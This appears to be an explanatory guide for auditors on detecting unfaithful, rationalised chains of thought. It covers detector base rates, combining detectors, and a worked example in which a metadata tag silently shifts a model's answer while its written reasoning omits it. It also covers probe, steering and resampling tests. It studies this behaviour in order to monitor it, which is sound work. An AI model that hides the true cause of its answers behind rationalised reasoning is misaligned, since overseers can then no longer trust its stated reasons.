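A detector's AUC doesn't tell an auditor how many of its flags to believe, because that also depends on how common rationalised answers are. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are rationalised, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the rest. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) It raises 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so only 32% of its flags are right. If $b$ is the share of answers that are rationalised, $s$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of other answers that it flags, then

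$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

| Rationalised answers per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 250 | 225 | 75 | 75% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of positive and negative cases, as in the last row. The same detector will look much worse where the fault is rare.

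The true rate of unfaithful chains of thought is uncertain. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a set of human-labelled chains of thought, reports that over 15–25% are unfaithful even for the strongest models tested. Arcuschin and colleagues used questions without hints and a much stricter definition, and flagged fewer than 1% of pairs for some models. An auditor can get a better estimate for a suspected influence by removing it from a random sample of prompts and rerunning them.

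Munigety found that the best monitor depended on the assumed error rate and the costs of missed errors and false alarms. In a hypothetical service, 2% of replies contained an error, a missed error cost \$50 and a false alarm cost \$0.42. Errors would cost \$1,000 per 1,000 replies without a monitor, and the expected cost with the best monitor was \$8.96.

A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it has the same error rates as the one in the example, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's. On average, 40.5 rationalised answers and 9.5 others would then get both flags, so 81% of the answers with both flags would be rationalised. If both detectors tended to flag hard questions, many of their false alarms would coincide and the second would add much less.

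### One hinted answer from start to finish

In an example from Mirtaheri and Belkin, a model answered A to a multiple-choice question but switched to B when a metadata tag marked B as correct. GPT-5-nano read the chain of thought and missed the tag's influence, but Mirtaheri and Belkin's probe detected it. An auditor could investigate a case like this in six steps. The numbers in these steps are again invented.

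The auditor starts by running both prompts 30 times, with random sampling turned on. The model answers B in 27 runs with the tag and in 3 without it. If the tag never pushes the model away from B, the chance that a particular B answer depended on it is

$$\frac{p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}}{p_{\text{with}}} = \frac{0.9 - 0.1}{0.9} \approx 89\%$$

A tag that marks C as correct is a good control. If the answers move to C, the model is responding to the tag's content and not just to the extra text.

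Next, the auditor reads the 27 chains that led to B. Two mention the tag, and the other 25 contain arguments for B without mentioning it. Those arguments may still have helped produce the answer.

To test this, the auditor removes the concluding statement from each of the 25 chains and pastes the rest into the prompt without the tag. If the model still chooses B in 20 cases, the written argument is usually enough to produce that answer. If it goes back to A in most cases, the tag probably also had a more direct effect. The auditor can then change a decisive step in the argument, making the change everywhere the step appears, because Kang and colleagues' model often ignored an edit to only one copy of a number.

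A probe trained on other questions can show whether the activations predict B before the reasoning starts. But the probe may only be detecting which option the tag marks, since the tag is in the prompt. Runs where the model saw the tag and still answered A can test this. If the probe predicts A in those runs, it is tracking more than the tag.

The auditor can then steer against the probe's direction just before the reasoning, shifting the activation by no more than the usual difference between runs with and without the tag. Suppose 18 of the 27 answers return to A, while a random vector of the same size changes only one. That would be good evidence that the direction can affect the choice.

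Tracing a circuit is worth the effort only if a specific question remains. In Haiku's cosine problem, for example, the question was where a suspicious number in the argument came from. An auditor without a suitable replacement model would have to train one first.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| B is common with the tag and rare without it | The tag affected the answer | Whether it worked through the written reasoning |
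| The chain doesn't mention the tag | The chain leaves out a cause | Whether the steps it does give are accurate and used |
| The pasted chain leads to B without the tag | The written argument is enough to produce B | Whether the model relied on it in the original run |
| A probe predicts B before the reasoning | The activations contain information that predicts B | Whether the model has settled on B or uses that information |
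| Steering restores A and random vectors don't | The direction can affect the answer | Whether it did so in the original run, since steering can create the unnatural activations that Grant and colleagues describe |
| A graph links the tag to a step in the argument | A likely route to one token | Why the model attended to the tag, and anything the replacement model missed |

An auditor who wants to use a finding for monitoring should repeat the tests on reworded prompts. When Munigety changed the wording or the names in his prompts, removing features had much weaker effects, even where the features still responded to the same things.

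### When two tests disagree

Tests can seem to disagree when they measure different things. If removing the tag and editing the reasoning each change the answer, both results can be right, because the tag may have affected the answer through the reasoning. If a probe can read the tagged option from the model's activations but steering has no effect on the answer, the auditor should conclude only that the information is present.

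If steering changes the answer but removing the tag does not, the rerun without the tag is better evidence of whether the answer depended on the tag, because it tests the tag itself on ordinary text.

Faithfulness tests can disagree substantially with human judgements. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared several tests with the human labels in FaithCoT-Bench, where people judged 340 of about 1,300 chains of thought unfaithful. One test removes steps and measures how much the probability of the answer changes, assuming that a larger change means more faithful reasoning. Its AUC was 0.349, so it tended to rate unfaithful chains as more faithful than faithful ones. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model which has really solved a problem can work out the answer again without the missing step, while a rationalised answer may depend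 more on the written reasoning.

How well the methods detected unfaithful chains also depended on whether the answer was correct. A language model that judged the text had an AUC of 0.830 on correct answers and 0.679 on wrong ones. Of the unfaithful chains, 69% ended in wrong answers, and on these answers none of the step-removal or other automatic scores did detectably better than chance. Probes could detect unfaithful chains among Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers and among Qwen 2.5 7B's correct ones. The human labels aren't ground truth either. People made them by judging the written reasoning, so they may favour a judge that reads the same text.

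The auditor should decide beforehand which result would count against the explanation, then give the most weight to the test that changes the suspected cause and disturbs the model least. Taking a majority vote would be a mistake, because several tests can share a weakness and outnumber the only one that works on that kind of case. If two suitable tests still disagree after more runs and better controls, the auditor should report the cause as unresolved.
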